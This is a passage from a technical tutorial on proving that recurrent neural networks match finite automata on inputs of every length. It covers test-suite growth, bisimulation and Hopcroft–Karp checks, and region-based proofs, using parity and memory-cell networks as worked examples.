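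The number of extra states is what makes the method expensive. For parity, the suite has 3 × 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 strings.

| Extra states allowed | Strings in the parity suite |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 6,143 |
| 20 | 6,291,455 |
| 40 | 6.6 trillion |
| 148 (enough for the halving network) | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |

*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) gives the general growth rate as n² |Σ|ᵏ⁺¹ tests, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. Later methods often produce smaller test suites in practice by choosing better separating strings for the end of each test, but none improves on the W-method in the worst case.

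A variation on the delayed fault shows why no method can avoid the exponential growth. Instead of 21 zeros, choose any string w of length 21 and build a machine that tracks parity correctly but switches to the wrong state after reading w from the start. As before, it needs 21 extra states, beyond Even and Odd, to follow w. It is wrong only on strings that begin with w, so a complete suite must include at least one such string for each of the 2²¹ choices of w, or at least 2,097,152 tests. Moore used a similar example, a machine that works like a combination lock, so he already knew how quickly the number of tests grows.

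### Other assumptions about the tested machine

Frederick Hennie noted the same growth in 1964 and called for methods that would stay practical when the number of states could increase appreciably. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue that a small limit on extra states is rarely realistic, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They address the problem by assuming instead that every state is close to a known one. Their fault domains contain every machine in which each state can be reached by a string from a set A (usually the target's state cover) followed by at most k more symbols.

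This works because the proof of the W-method above uses the limit on the number of states only to show that strings from C followed by at most k symbols reach all of M. If the tester assumes this directly, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and M can have many more states. With k = 10, the 6,143 parity tests cover machines with up to 3,071 states instead of 12. Vaandrager and Melse prove the corresponding result for two families of methods, Wp and HSI, which include the W-method. They also give counterexamples for H, SPY and SPYH, three methods that reduce the test suite further. Suites from these methods are complete for a limited number of states but can miss faults in the larger domains.

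The new assumption suits a program in which a bug creates many extra states a few steps away from normal operation. It is harder to justify for a recurrent network whose hidden state drifts a little with each symbol. The state Z₂₀ of the delayed-fault machine is 20 symbols away from the start, and the single-precision halving network reaches 0, where its errors begin, only after reading 150 1s. Both machines lie outside the fault domain for k = 10 and pass all 6,143 tests.

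Sometimes the network only has to be right on the strings that the rest of a system can send to it. Larrauri and Bloem study this case, describing the possible inputs with a second automaton called the context. They prove that if two states of the specification respond differently to some string that the context allows, then their responses differ on an allowed string no longer than the product of the number of states in each automaton. (If the two states come with different contexts, one context must allow everything that the other does.) Their algorithms handled combined systems with up to a thousand states. The arithmetic controllers of Papazov and colleagues also receive restricted inputs, since each move determines which symbol the controller reads next. But the controllers work on an unbounded grid, which a finite context automaton cannot fully describe.

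Kocsis and colleagues extend complete suites to nondeterministic automata and to weighted automata, which assign a number to each string instead of a yes or no. They work out integer weights in detail, while earlier work had described weights from a field, such as the rational numbers. In exact arithmetic, the halving network without its threshold is a single-state weighted automaton, because each symbol multiplies the hidden number by a fixed weight. But a suite for weighted automata tests whether two machines assign the same numbers, whereas equivalence to the parity automaton only requires the network's numbers to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

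### How many states does a network have?

The m + n − 2 bound also applies to a recurrent network at fixed precision, which has at most 2ᵇᴰ states if its hidden state consists of D numbers of b bits each. With this bound alone, a checker would need to test all strings up to length 2ᵇᴰ to prove that the network is equivalent to parity.

| Hidden state | Possible states and test length | Strings to run |
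|---|---|---|
| 1 number of 4 bits | 16 | 131,071 |
| 1 number of 8 bits | 256 | 2.3 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 1 number of 32 bits | 4.3 billion | a number with 1.3 billion digits |
| 15 numbers of 32 bits | 2⁴⁸⁰, about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ | 2 to the power 2⁴⁸⁰ + 1, minus 1 |

Even a small network can require strings too long to run. The controller that Papazov and colleagues trained to simulate Turing machines has 4,335 parameters, which corresponds to a hidden state of 15 numbers, and it learned from a machine with 15 states. If each number takes 32 bits, running just one string of the required length would take about 10¹¹⁹ years at 10¹⁸ symbols per second. The W-method doesn't help, because the controller could have 2⁴⁸⁰ − 15 more states than the machine it learned from. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size,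 so the required strings can be even longer.

The count is so high because it includes every pattern of bits that the hidden state could hold. Many of these patterns may never occur, and many of those that do may lead to identical behavior. The halving network's hidden state is a single 32-bit number, so the count is 4.3 billion, but the network's minimal automaton has 150 states. A proof that a network has few states would make the tests short enough to run, but the tests cannot provide that proof.

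Tests can only show that a machine has at least a certain number of states. If they find k prefixes such that some continuation distinguishes each pair, the machine has at least k states, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Tests can't set an upper limit, because by Moore's theorem a larger machine could always have given the same results. For example, with strings up to length 20, a tester finds only two of the halving network's 150 classes. For the same reason, a few tidy clusters among the hidden vectors on a sample of strings don't justify setting m to the number of clusters.

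A network's design can limit how many states it has. If a network rounds its whole hidden state to 4 bits after every symbol, it has at most 16 states, whatever its weights are. When a network is built from parts, the limits on the parts multiply. According to the MIT lecture, if a machine with M states feeds its output into one with N states, the combined machine has at most MN states.

One type of controller studied by Papazov and colleagues has probabilistic transitions. Replacing each set of probabilities with its most likely outcome turns a controller with d hidden numbers into a machine with at most d states. For a 15-state target and nine symbols, the W-method could then check a simplified machine with 15 states using at most 15 × 10 × 14 = 2,100 tests. Passing these tests would show that the simplified machine is equivalent to the target, but extending the result to the original network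 requires further assumptions about the network's numerical stability.

The most direct way to prove a limit on m is to list every hidden state that the network can reach. Starting from h₀, the checker computes the next hidden vector for each symbol, adds any vector that is not yet on the list, and continues from the new ones. If every next vector is already on the list, no string can lead to a new one, and m is at most the length of the list. For the halving network in single precision, the search stops after finding 151 values (counting +0 and −0 as one). The general bound then requires tests only up to length 151, which is still about 6 × 10⁴⁵ strings. The checker can skip these tests and compare the 151 values directly with the states of the parity automaton.

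## How does a bisimulation check prove equivalence for inputs of every length?

If a checker can list every state that a network reaches, it can pair each one with a state of the target automaton and check that the pairs form a bisimulation. This only requires following single symbols, so the checker doesn't need to run long strings.

### Three conditions on pairs of states

Let M be the machine under test, with start state s₀, and let A be the target automaton, with start state q₀. We write s·a for the state reached from s after the symbol a, and s·w for the state reached after the string w. A set R of pairs (s, q), with s a state of M and q a state of A, is a bisimulation if it meets three conditions.

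1. R contains (s₀, q₀).
2. If R contains (s, q), then s and q have the same output.
3. If R contains (s, q), then it also contains (s·a, q·a) for every symbol a.

If such a set R exists, it contains (s₀·w, q₀·w) for every string w, by induction on the length of w. Condition 1 covers the empty string. If R contains the pair for w, then by condition 3 it also contains the pair for wa, for any symbol a. By condition 2, M and A therefore give the same output on every string.

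For example, one machine counts 1s modulo 4 and accepts in states 0 and 2. We pair its state 0 with the parity automaton's state Even, follow each symbol, and write down every new pair of states.

| Pair | Outputs | Next pair on 0 | Next pair on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, Even) | both accept | (0, Even) | (1, Odd) |
| (1, Odd) | both reject | (1, Odd) | (2, Even) |
| (2, Even) | both accept | (2, Even) | (3, Odd) |
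| (3, Odd) | both reject | (3, Odd) | (0, Even) |

The check finds no new pairs after four pairs and eight transitions, so the two machines are equivalent. Testing only inputs and outputs would take 31 strings with an exhaustive check or 23 with the W-method, and would also require assuming that the machine has at most four states. The table doesn't require this assumption because it contains every state the machine can reach. It is also a certificate, since anyone can verify its rows without knowing how we found them.

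Conversely, if M and A are equivalent, let R be the set of pairs (s₀·w, q₀·w) for all strings w. R meets condition 1 because w can be the empty string, condition 2 because M and A give the same output on every w, and condition 3 because wa is a string whenever w is. So two deterministic machines are equivalent if and only if a bisimulation exists between them. *Checking NFA equivalence with bisimulations up to congruence* (Bonchi and Pous, 2013) states this result in a slightly more general form, for any two states of one automaton.

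Nondeterministic machines can accept the same strings without being bisimilar. Suppose one machine reads a and can then read either b or c, while another has two transitions on a, one to a state that allows only b and one to a state that allows only c. Both accept only the strings ab and ac. But once the second machine moves to the state that allows only b, it cannot match the first machine's move on c, so no bisimulation exists. Recurrent networks with a fixed decision rule and reproducible arithmetic are deterministic, so they don't have this problem.

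Neither proof requires a finite number of states. For the halving network in exact arithmetic, we can pair every positive number with Even and every negative number with Odd. Reading a 0 keeps the sign and reading a 1 flips it, so this infinite set of pairs is a bisimulation. But a checker that lists pairs one at a time would never finish.

### The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm

*A Linear Algorithm for Testing Equivalence of Finite Automata* (John Hopcroft and Richard Karp, 1971) describes a fast way to search for a bisimulation. The version below keeps a queue of state pairs to check, along with the string that led to each pair. It also groups the states of both machines into classes. If the two machines are equivalent, all the states in a class must be equivalent to each other.

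1. Put each state in a class of its own. Put (s₀, q₀) in the queue with the empty string.
2. Take the first pair (s, q) from the queue, with its string w. If s and q are already in the same class, drop the pair and take the next one.
3. If s and q have different outputs, stop and report w as a distinguishing string.
4. Otherwise merge the classes of s and q. For each symbol a, add (s·a, q·a) to the queue with the string wa. Return to step 2.
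5. If the queue is empty, stop. The machines are equivalent.

A machine that counts 1s modulo 3 and accepts when the remainder is 0 or 2 shows what happens when the two machines differ. Reading a 0 never changes the pair of states, so the table includes only the steps that read a 1.

| String | Pair | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, Even) | both accept | merge |
| 1 | (1, Odd) | both reject | merge |
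| 11 | (2, Even) | both accept | merge |
| 111 | (0, Odd) | accept, reject | conflict |

The counter accepts 111 because it has returned to 0, while the parity automaton rejects it. Since the queue handles shorter strings first, the reported string is always a shortest distinguishing string. *Algorithms for testing equivalence of finite automata* (Norton, 2009) describes a grading tool for a teaching program in which students draw automata. The tool can give students a distinguishing string when their answer is wrong.

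Merging states into classes saves work when both machines have redundant states. Suppose we compare a counter of 1s modulo 1,000 with one modulo 998, both accepting at even numbers. The two counters pass through 499,000 different pairs before they return to their starting pair. But the algorithm starts with only 1,998 classes, one per state, and each merge removes one. It stops after 1,996 merges, with one class for even counts and one for odd counts.

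The algorithm can safely drop a pair of states x and y that are already in the same class, without following their transitions. A chain of states connects x to y, and the algorithm has merged each neighbouring pair in the chain directly. Neighbours have equal outputs, so x and y do too. When the queue is empty, every symbol leads each pair of neighbours into a common class, so it does the same for x and y. The set of all pairs within a class is therefore closed under every symbol, and because paired states also have equal outputs, it is a bisimulation. Bonchi and Pous call the smaller set that the algorithm records a bisimulation up to equivalence.

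Hopcroft and Karp's abstract gives a running time proportional to the number of states in the larger automaton times the number of symbols. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) gives a slightly more careful bound. The algorithm stores the classes in a union-find structure, which looks up and merges sets in almost constant time. For machines with m and n states over k symbols, the running time is of order k(m + n) + (m + n)α(m + n), where α grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any machine that could exist in practice.

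The original algorithm compared outputs only at the end. Almeida and colleagues compare them for each pair as it comes up, so the check can stop as early as the first pair. Their pseudocode stores a representative of each state's class instead of the state actually reached. A conflict still proves that the machines differ, but the symbols that led to it may not form a counterexample, because a representative can differ from the state it stands for.

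Checking a network against a minimal automaton does not require the classes. If the two are equivalent, each reachable network state pairs with exactly one automaton state, because two automaton states paired with the same network state would be equivalent to each other, and a minimal automaton has no two equivalent states. A simple list then has as many pairs as the network has reachable states, which is also the number of merges. If a network state is paired with a second automaton state, the machines differ. This happens in the modulo-3 example, where state 0 pairs first with Even and then, after 111, with Odd.

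A list is also easier to build in parallel. In *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) note that maintaining a union-find structure across thousands of GPU threads is very difficult. They store the pairs in a hash table instead and use a model checker that can explore hundreds of millions to billions of states. Their timing experiments compared artificial automata with themselves, so that no early conflict would cut the search short. If step 3 is changed to report a conflict only when the first machine accepts and the second rejects, the same search tests whether the first machine's language is contained in the second's.

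### Minimising both machines instead

The other standard method is to minimise both machines and check whether the results are identical apart from the names of their states. The best known minimisation algorithm, which Hopcroft also published in 1971, runs in O(kn log n) time for n states and k symbols. It splits classes of states, as does the refinement argument behind the m + n − 2 bound, whereas Hopcroft–Karp starts with each state in its own class and merges classes.

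Minimisation finds every pair of equivalent states, while a simple search from the two start states finds only the pairs that follow from comparing them. In Bonchi and Pous's terms, minimisation computes the largest bisimulation, and the search computes the smallest one that contains the start pair. For the modulo-4 counter, minimisation merges state 0 with 2 and state 1 with 3, which shows that half the states are redundant.

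A search from the start pair can run "on the fly" because it needs only the start state and a way to compute the next one, whereas minimisation needs the whole machine before it can begin. A recurrent network has no ready-made transition table, and writing one for every possible hidden state is infeasible. The search can instead use the network's update function to compute each transition as needed.

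### A recurrent network whose hidden vectors repeat exactly

For some recurrent networks this search finishes quickly. The following network has two hidden numbers, u and v, which both start at 0. It reads a symbol x, which is 0 or 1, and computes

u′ = ReLU(u − 2v + x)  and  v′ = ReLU(u − 2v + x − 1).

The ReLU activation function replaces negative numbers with 0. The network accepts if its score, 1/2 − u + 2v, is greater than 0. The quantity u − 2v is always 0 or 1, depending on the parity of the number of 1s read so far. The search finds three pairs.

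| Hidden vector (u, v) | Score | Paired with | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 0.5 | Even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | Odd | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | Even | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Every next vector is already in the table, paired with the correct state of the parity automaton. This proves that the network is equivalent to the parity automaton on strings of every length. Two 32-bit numbers could store about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ hidden vectors, but this network reaches only three, and two of those, (0, 0) and (2, 1), behave identically. The proof also holds on real hardware, because the calculation uses only small integers and one half, which the usual floating-point formats store exactly. The order of additions therefore makes no difference.

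The search can also find rounding errors that tests would probably miss. For the halving network in single precision, it follows the powers of −1/2 until they become too small to store. After 300 network steps, it reaches the pair (0, Even), where the network rejects and the automaton accepts, and returns the string of 150 1s as a counterexample.

The checker has to compare hidden vectors bit for bit, as in an exhaustive check that skips repeats. If the next vector depends on the batch size, the network has no single transition function, and the table doesn't prove equivalence for runs with another batch size.

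### Hidden states that merge during training

The two-unit network's hidden vectors repeat exactly because its weights were chosen by hand. Gradient descent trains a network to produce correct outputs on the training strings, which doesn't require hidden vectors to coincide. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe, 2025) studies why they nevertheless come together when a network learns the streaming parity task, in which it reports the parity of a string of any length.

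They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all strings up to length 10, about 2,000 strings, starting from small random weights. After each pass through the training data, they extracted an automaton from the hidden vectors. At first it had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network was in effect memorising the strings. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings fell suddenly, at about the same time for every length. They tested the network on strings up to length 10,000.

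Their explanation is that the output changes continuously with the hidden vector. Suppose two prefixes should produce the same output after every continuation, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's hidden vector towards the first then also moves its output towards the correct answer, so training tends to pull the two together. In their simplified model, two prefixes merge if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and if

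N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C.

Here N grows with the amount of training data, G is the scale of the initial weights, m is the length of the shorter prefix, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Since G is less than 1, the left side increases with m, so long prefixes should merge more easily than short ones.

The experiments fit this model well. All 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that merged agreed on all future outputs. If merging had ignored parity, about half would have disagreed. A bisimulation with a minimal automaton requires this agreement, because no state of the network may pair with both Even and Odd. Merging started only above a certain prefix length, and many short prefixes kept separate states. The final automaton therefore had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm reduced it to the parity automaton.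 Van Rossem and Saxe also checked whether the hidden vectors were simply all shrinking towards each other, and found that the average distance between them increased throughout training.

They found similar patterns with another activation function and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found merging in the attention patterns but not in the hidden vectors.

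Merging depended on the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set, but with too little data or initial weights that were too large, the automaton remained a tree and the network scored 50% on strings of length 100, no better than guessing. With enough data and small enough initial weights, the score jumped to 100%.

### What training on all short strings guarantees

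Van Rossem and Saxe remark that, once the learned automaton is finite, equivalence is guaranteed if the training data contains all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task automaton, because the data then reaches all of its reachable states. The task automaton for parity has two states, so all strings up to length 2 should be enough. The modulo-3 counter is a counterexample, since it is finite and agrees with the parity automaton on all seven of these strings but fails on 111.

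The missing condition is a limit on the size of the *learned* automaton. By the m + n − 2 bound, agreement up to length 10 with a two-state target proves equivalence only if the learned automaton has at most 10 states. The automaton in this study was probably larger. If the 103,460 merged pairs are all the pairs of training strings that ended in the same state in one run, the automaton must have had more than 20 states, because with fewer states more pairs would have ended in the same state. The delayed-fault machine shows that an automaton of about this size can match the target on short strings and still fail on longer ones.

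A network can score perfectly at the training length and still fail on longer inputs. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) shows this for another kind of recurrent network, the linear recurrent network, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and then adds a vector, both of which depend on the current symbol. On parity, these networks were typically perfect at the training length of 32 but at chance at length 512. Setting the added vector to zero in the trained networks made all five runs solve parity at length 512. With the same change, only two of five runs generalised on counting modulo 3.

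For the streaming parity network, there is also an argument that doesn't rely on the length bound. The extracted automaton is finite and explicit, so a checker can compare it directly with the parity automaton. The reduction to two states does this, and it proves that the two automata are equivalent, however many states the extracted one has. Whether the network is also equivalent depends on how faithful the extraction is.

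### Equal vectors and nearby vectors

Van Rossem and Saxe justify their extraction by pointing out that two strings with the same hidden vector will still have the same vector after the same symbol is added to both, so no later input can distinguish them. This is correct for equal vectors, but the extraction algorithm also combines vectors that are within 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

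Two vectors that start close together can move apart as the network reads more symbols. If the update function can stretch distances by 10% per symbol, for example, a gap of 0.01 can grow to more than 1 after 49 symbols. The extracted transitions may not be well defined, since two vectors in one cluster can lead to different clusters. Closeness is also not transitive, since x can be close to y, and y to z, without x being close to z. So condition 3 may hold for the extracted automaton and fail for the network.

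A small change to the two-unit network shows how much this can matter. We add a third hidden number, c, which starts at 0 and increases by 0.00004 with every symbol, and subtract it from the score. In exact arithmetic, a string of length n with an even number of 1s now scores 0.5 − 0.00004n. The network is correct on every string up to length 12,499 and rejects all longer strings.

On strings up to length 10, c never exceeds 0.0004, far below the 1% tolerance. The extraction would therefore return the same three states as before, which reduce to the parity automaton. The network would also pass every test up to length 10,000. Nothing suggests that the trained networks contain a slow counter like this, but neither the extracted automaton nor the tests rule one out.

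A search that merges only identical vectors would find the fault. Because c differs at every length, the search keeps finding new vectors, but at most three at each length, so it would reach a conflict after about 37,500 pairs and report a string of length 12,500. On a trained network with 100 hidden numbers, exact repeats may be so rare that the search grows about as fast as the number of possible strings. A proof then has to pair whole regions of hidden vectors with the automaton's states and show that each symbol sends every region into the region for the correct next state.

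## How can the check be made when hidden states are real-valued vectors?

When hidden vectors seldom repeat exactly, the checker can assign each state of the target automaton a set of hidden vectors, called a region, and prove facts about all the vectors in a region at once.

### Three conditions on regions

Let X(q) be the region for state q, and let f(h, a) be the network's next hidden vector when it reads the symbol a from hidden vector h. The checker has to prove three things.

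1. The initial vector h₀ is in X(q₀).
2. Every vector in X(q) gives the same output as q.
3. If h is in X(q), then f(h, a) is in X(q·a), for every symbol a.

These match the three conditions on pairs of states, so the set of all pairs (h, q) with h in X(q) is a bisimulation. The network and the automaton therefore agree on strings of every length. The set usually contains infinitely many pairs, but the number of claims to prove is finite. For n states and k symbols, there is one claim about the start, n about outputs and nk about transitions.

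*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online book on discrete-time recurrent neural networks, gives essentially these conditions and also requires the regions to be disjoint. If the automaton is minimal, disjointness follows from the other conditions, because a vector in two regions would have to behave like two inequivalent states. The regions don't have to cover the whole space. They can contain many vectors that no string produces, so the conditions are stricter than equivalence.

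Every correct network has regions that meet the conditions, because we can let X(q) be all the vectors that behave like q on every continuation. But these sets may be too complicated to describe. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, studied networks that keep working when small errors disturb the hidden state. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* reports Casey's result that such a network must have disjoint, closed regions with some thickness, one for each state of the automaton. The halving network isn't robust in this way, because its hidden number gets so close to 0 that an error of any fixed size can eventually change its sign.

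### A memory cell with one hidden number

A memory cell stores one bit. It reads the symbols set, reset and hold, and outputs 1 if the last symbol other than hold was set. The target automaton has two states, One and Zero, and starts in Zero. A network with a single hidden number can do the same job:

h′ = tanh(2h + 3.2x), with x = 1 for set, −1 for reset and 0 for hold.

It starts at h₀ = −0.9 and outputs 1 if h is greater than 0. In exact arithmetic, a set followed by repeated holds produces infinitely many values, which increase towards about 0.9575 without reaching it, so a list of hidden values would never be complete.

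We choose the interval [0.8, 1] as the region for One and [−1, −0.8] as the region for Zero. The starting hidden state is in the region for Zero, and every number in each region has the right sign. With two states and three symbols, there are six transitions to check. Since tanh is increasing, the two ends of an interval determine where the whole interval goes.

| Region | Symbol | 2h + 3.2x | New h | Required region |
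|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | set | 4.8 to 5.2 | 0.999 to 1 | One |
| One | hold | 1.6 to 2 | 0.921 to 0.965 | One |
| One | reset | −1.6 to −1.2 | −0.922 to −0.833 | Zero |
| Zero | set | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.833 to 0.922 | One |
| Zero | hold | −2 to −1.6 | −0.965 to −0.921 | Zero |
| Zero | reset | −5.2 to −4.8 | −1 to −0.999 | Zero |

Each interval of new values lies inside the required region, so the network is equivalent to the automaton on strings of every length. The proof still holds with a rounding error of up to 0.03 at every step, as long as h stays between −1 and 1, because even the tightest cases clear the edge of the region by more than 0.03.

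Some other regions also work. With [0.5, 1] and [−1, −0.5], the same six checks pass even with an error of up to 0.26 per step. With [0.9, 1] and [−1, −0.9], the proof fails because a set symbol takes −1 only to 0.834, which is below 0.9. The network is still correct, but these regions are too small to prove it.

### A memory cell that forgets

Now we reduce the recurrent weight from 2 to 0.9 and add a small bias:

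h′ = tanh(0.9h + 3.2x − 0.001).

Set and reset still give h the right sign, whatever its previous value, but hold causes trouble. The table shows the values of h after one set symbol.

| Holds after the set | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.341 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 37 | 0.0006 | 1 |
| 38 | −0.0005 | 0 |

The stored 1 turns into a 0 on the 38th hold, whatever came before the set. A stored 0 never flips, because a run of holds moves h towards −0.01. The shortest distinguishing string therefore has 39 symbols, and the network is correct on all 2 × 10¹⁸ shorter strings. Checking them all at a million strings per second would take about 64,000 years. The network's minimal automaton has 39 states (one for each number of holds from 0 to 37, and one for Zero), so the first error again comes exactly at the m + n − 2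 bound.

Trying to prove the network correct with regions would expose the fault immediately. An interval [a, 1] with a above 0 would have to map into itself on hold, but tanh(0.9a − 0.001) is always less than a. In the original cell, the recurrent weight of 2 pushes small values away from 0, towards a resting value on the same side. This requires a weight greater than 1, because every stored value fades with a smaller one.

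### Networks built to stay in their regions

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) proves that any DFA can be built into a recurrent network that classifies strings of every length correctly. The network has one neuron for each state and one for the output, all with values between 0 and 1. The current state's neuron has a high value and the other state neurons have low ones. If a symbol leads from state p to state q, the weight from p's neuron to q's neuron for that symbol is H. If q differs from p, p's neuron also has a weight of −H to itself for that symbol, which switches it off.

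The low signals are never exactly 0, and they can add up. If D neurons with low signals feed into the same neuron, the worst-case bound on the low signals, s, changes at each step as

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2Ds)/2)), starting from s = 0.

With H = 8 and D = 2, the bound settles at about 0.03. With D = 4, it rises from 0.018 through 0.032, 0.048, 0.078 and 0.18 to 0.86, which is too high to separate low signals from high ones. Omlin and Giles derive how large H must be for the low signals to stay below one fixed value and the high signal above another. These two values define a region for each state.

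Even with D = 1, H must be greater than 4, the same condition as in the memory cell. Setting h = 2s − 1 rescales the signal to run from −1 to 1, and the formula for D = 1 becomes h′ = tanh(Hh/4), so the recurrent weight is H/4.

Omlin and Giles tested the construction on a random automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made no errors once H was above 6.3. They report that an H of about 6 was enough for random automata of any size, but that H has to grow with the automaton's size if many states lead to the same state on one symbol. They describe the result as "only a proof of existence" and don't claim that training would find such weights.

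Some researchers have observed that trained networks get worse as strings get longer, because the hidden vectors that represent each state are unstable. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 1995 technical report by Tino, Horne and colleagues, shows how this happens in a small case. They trained a network with two recurrent neurons on a machine with four states, A to D. The symbol a leaves each state unchanged, and b moves the machine to the next state until it reaches D. The network reproduced its training set perfectly, but on repeated a's it had stable resting vectors only for A and D.

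Training had placed the hidden vectors for B and C on either side of the boundary between the vectors that end up at A's resting vector and those that end up at D's. Vectors near this boundary move slowly at first, so the output stayed correct for the short runs of a's in the training data. On longer runs, B's vector drifted towards D's resting vector, and C's drifted towards A's. The weakened memory cell loses its stored value in much the same way. A network with three recurrent neurons, trained on the same automaton, formed four resting vectors and did not have this problem.

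Drift is therefore common but not inevitable. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. Das and Mozer tried to prevent drift by designing a network, DOLCE, that treats each hidden vector as a noisy version of one of a finite set of states and learns to recover that state. If a network replaces its hidden vector with one of finitely many values after every symbol, the checker can again list the states one by one.

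### Checking regions in larger networks

When the hidden state has many numbers, the simplest region is a box, which gives each number its own interval. Interval arithmetic then bounds the next hidden vector. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the checker uses the lower end of each interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. It does the reverse for the highest value, then applies the activation function to both. If it also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up by enough, the result covers floating-point errors. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network on a single vector.

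However, a box bounds each hidden number separately, and in a network the numbers often depend on each other. The parity network with two hidden numbers, u and v, has two vectors for Even, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest box that contains both is 0 ≤ u ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. It also contains (2, 0), which the network rejects. The output check therefore fails, even though no string produces (2, 0) and the network is equivalent to the parity automaton.

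*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in networks that control agents, where boxes can include hidden states that no history could produce. It proposes measuring what fraction of possible hidden states leads to a violation, and proves that this counting problem is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely.

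Choosing better regions solves the problem for the parity network. Its behaviour depends only on s = u − 2v, so we can use the strip where s is between −0.4 and 0.4 for Even and the strip where s is between 0.6 and 1.4 for Odd.

| Region | Symbol | New s | Required region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | Even |
| Even | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | 0.6 to 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | −0.4 to 0.4 | Even |

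The score, 1/2 − s, is at least 0.1 throughout the strip for Even and at most −0.1 throughout the strip for Odd, so these four checks again prove equivalence. They leave no margin for error, because new values of s can reach the edge of a strip, and small errors on a long run of 0s could add up and push s out of it. This does not affect the proof here, because no rounding occurs in computing the hidden vectors that the network reaches.

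A solver can handle regions like these, which combine several hidden numbers in one constraint. For each state and symbol, it searches the state's region for a vector that the network maps outside the required next region. If it proves that no such vector exists, the transition is correct. The search can be exact for networks with ReLU units, but the problem is NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

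*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) used a solver in this way to check speaker-recognition networks. The aim was to prove that small changes to a recording would not make the network score the runner-up above the speaker it originally ranked first. The earlier method, unrolling, copies the network once for each time step and checks the whole chain. Jacoby and colleagues instead looked for an invariant, a bound on the hidden values that holds at the start and continues to hold after each step. On one small network, their tool checked a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

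On six larger networks, they proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries and got no answer on the other 931. For those, the solver found hidden values that satisfied the bounds but broke the property. It was unclear whether any recording could produce those values, so the network might have violated the property or the bounds might have been too loose. The bounds also widened with every time step, so the tool generally proved fewer queries on longer inputs, and a proof of equivalence for every length needs bounds that stay fixed.

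The tanh function adds another source of error because many verifiers enclose its curve between straight lines. Lin and Hong (2026) explain in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that the resulting errors pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. They reduce these errors by splitting intervals into smaller pieces, where the lines fit the curve more closely. (For ReLU, splitting removes the error completely.) Splitting at every time step would produce too many combinations, so they split only at the steps that matter most for the result. With fixed regions, errors can't accumulate over time because each check covers a single symbol and starts again from the whole region. But the next region still has to contain the computed result of that step, including its error.

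A successful proof would also bound how far the hidden state can deviate on inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues had to assume such a bound for one family of their trained networks.

### Regions suggested by clustering

Before checking any regions, someone has to find them. Many methods of extraction group nearby hidden vectors from a sample of strings into clusters and treat each cluster as a state. (Others ignore the hidden vectors and use only the network's answers to chosen strings.)

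In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that the states found in this way can be artefacts of the grouping. His example is a network of three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, some gave A and others B. After 50, they had spread over the whole range of the network's behaviour. However finely an observer divides the space, vectors that start in the same cell eventually move to different ones. The extracted machine then looks nondeterministic, although the network is deterministic.

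Kolen's other example is a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer records at regular intervals whether the point is on the left (l) or the right (r). Over all possible speeds, the observer gets runs of r's followed by runs of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. These sequences form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognise. With three zones instead of two, the same motion gives a context-sensitive language, which is a more complex type. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* argues more generally that observing a system more or less finely can change both its apparent number of states and its apparent complexity class.

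This is a serious objection to extracting an automaton from a sample, but it doesn't undermine a proof with regions. If the same symbol takes vectors from one region into two others, condition 3 fails and there is no proof. If two different sets of regions both meet the conditions, their automata are both equivalent to the network and therefore to each other.

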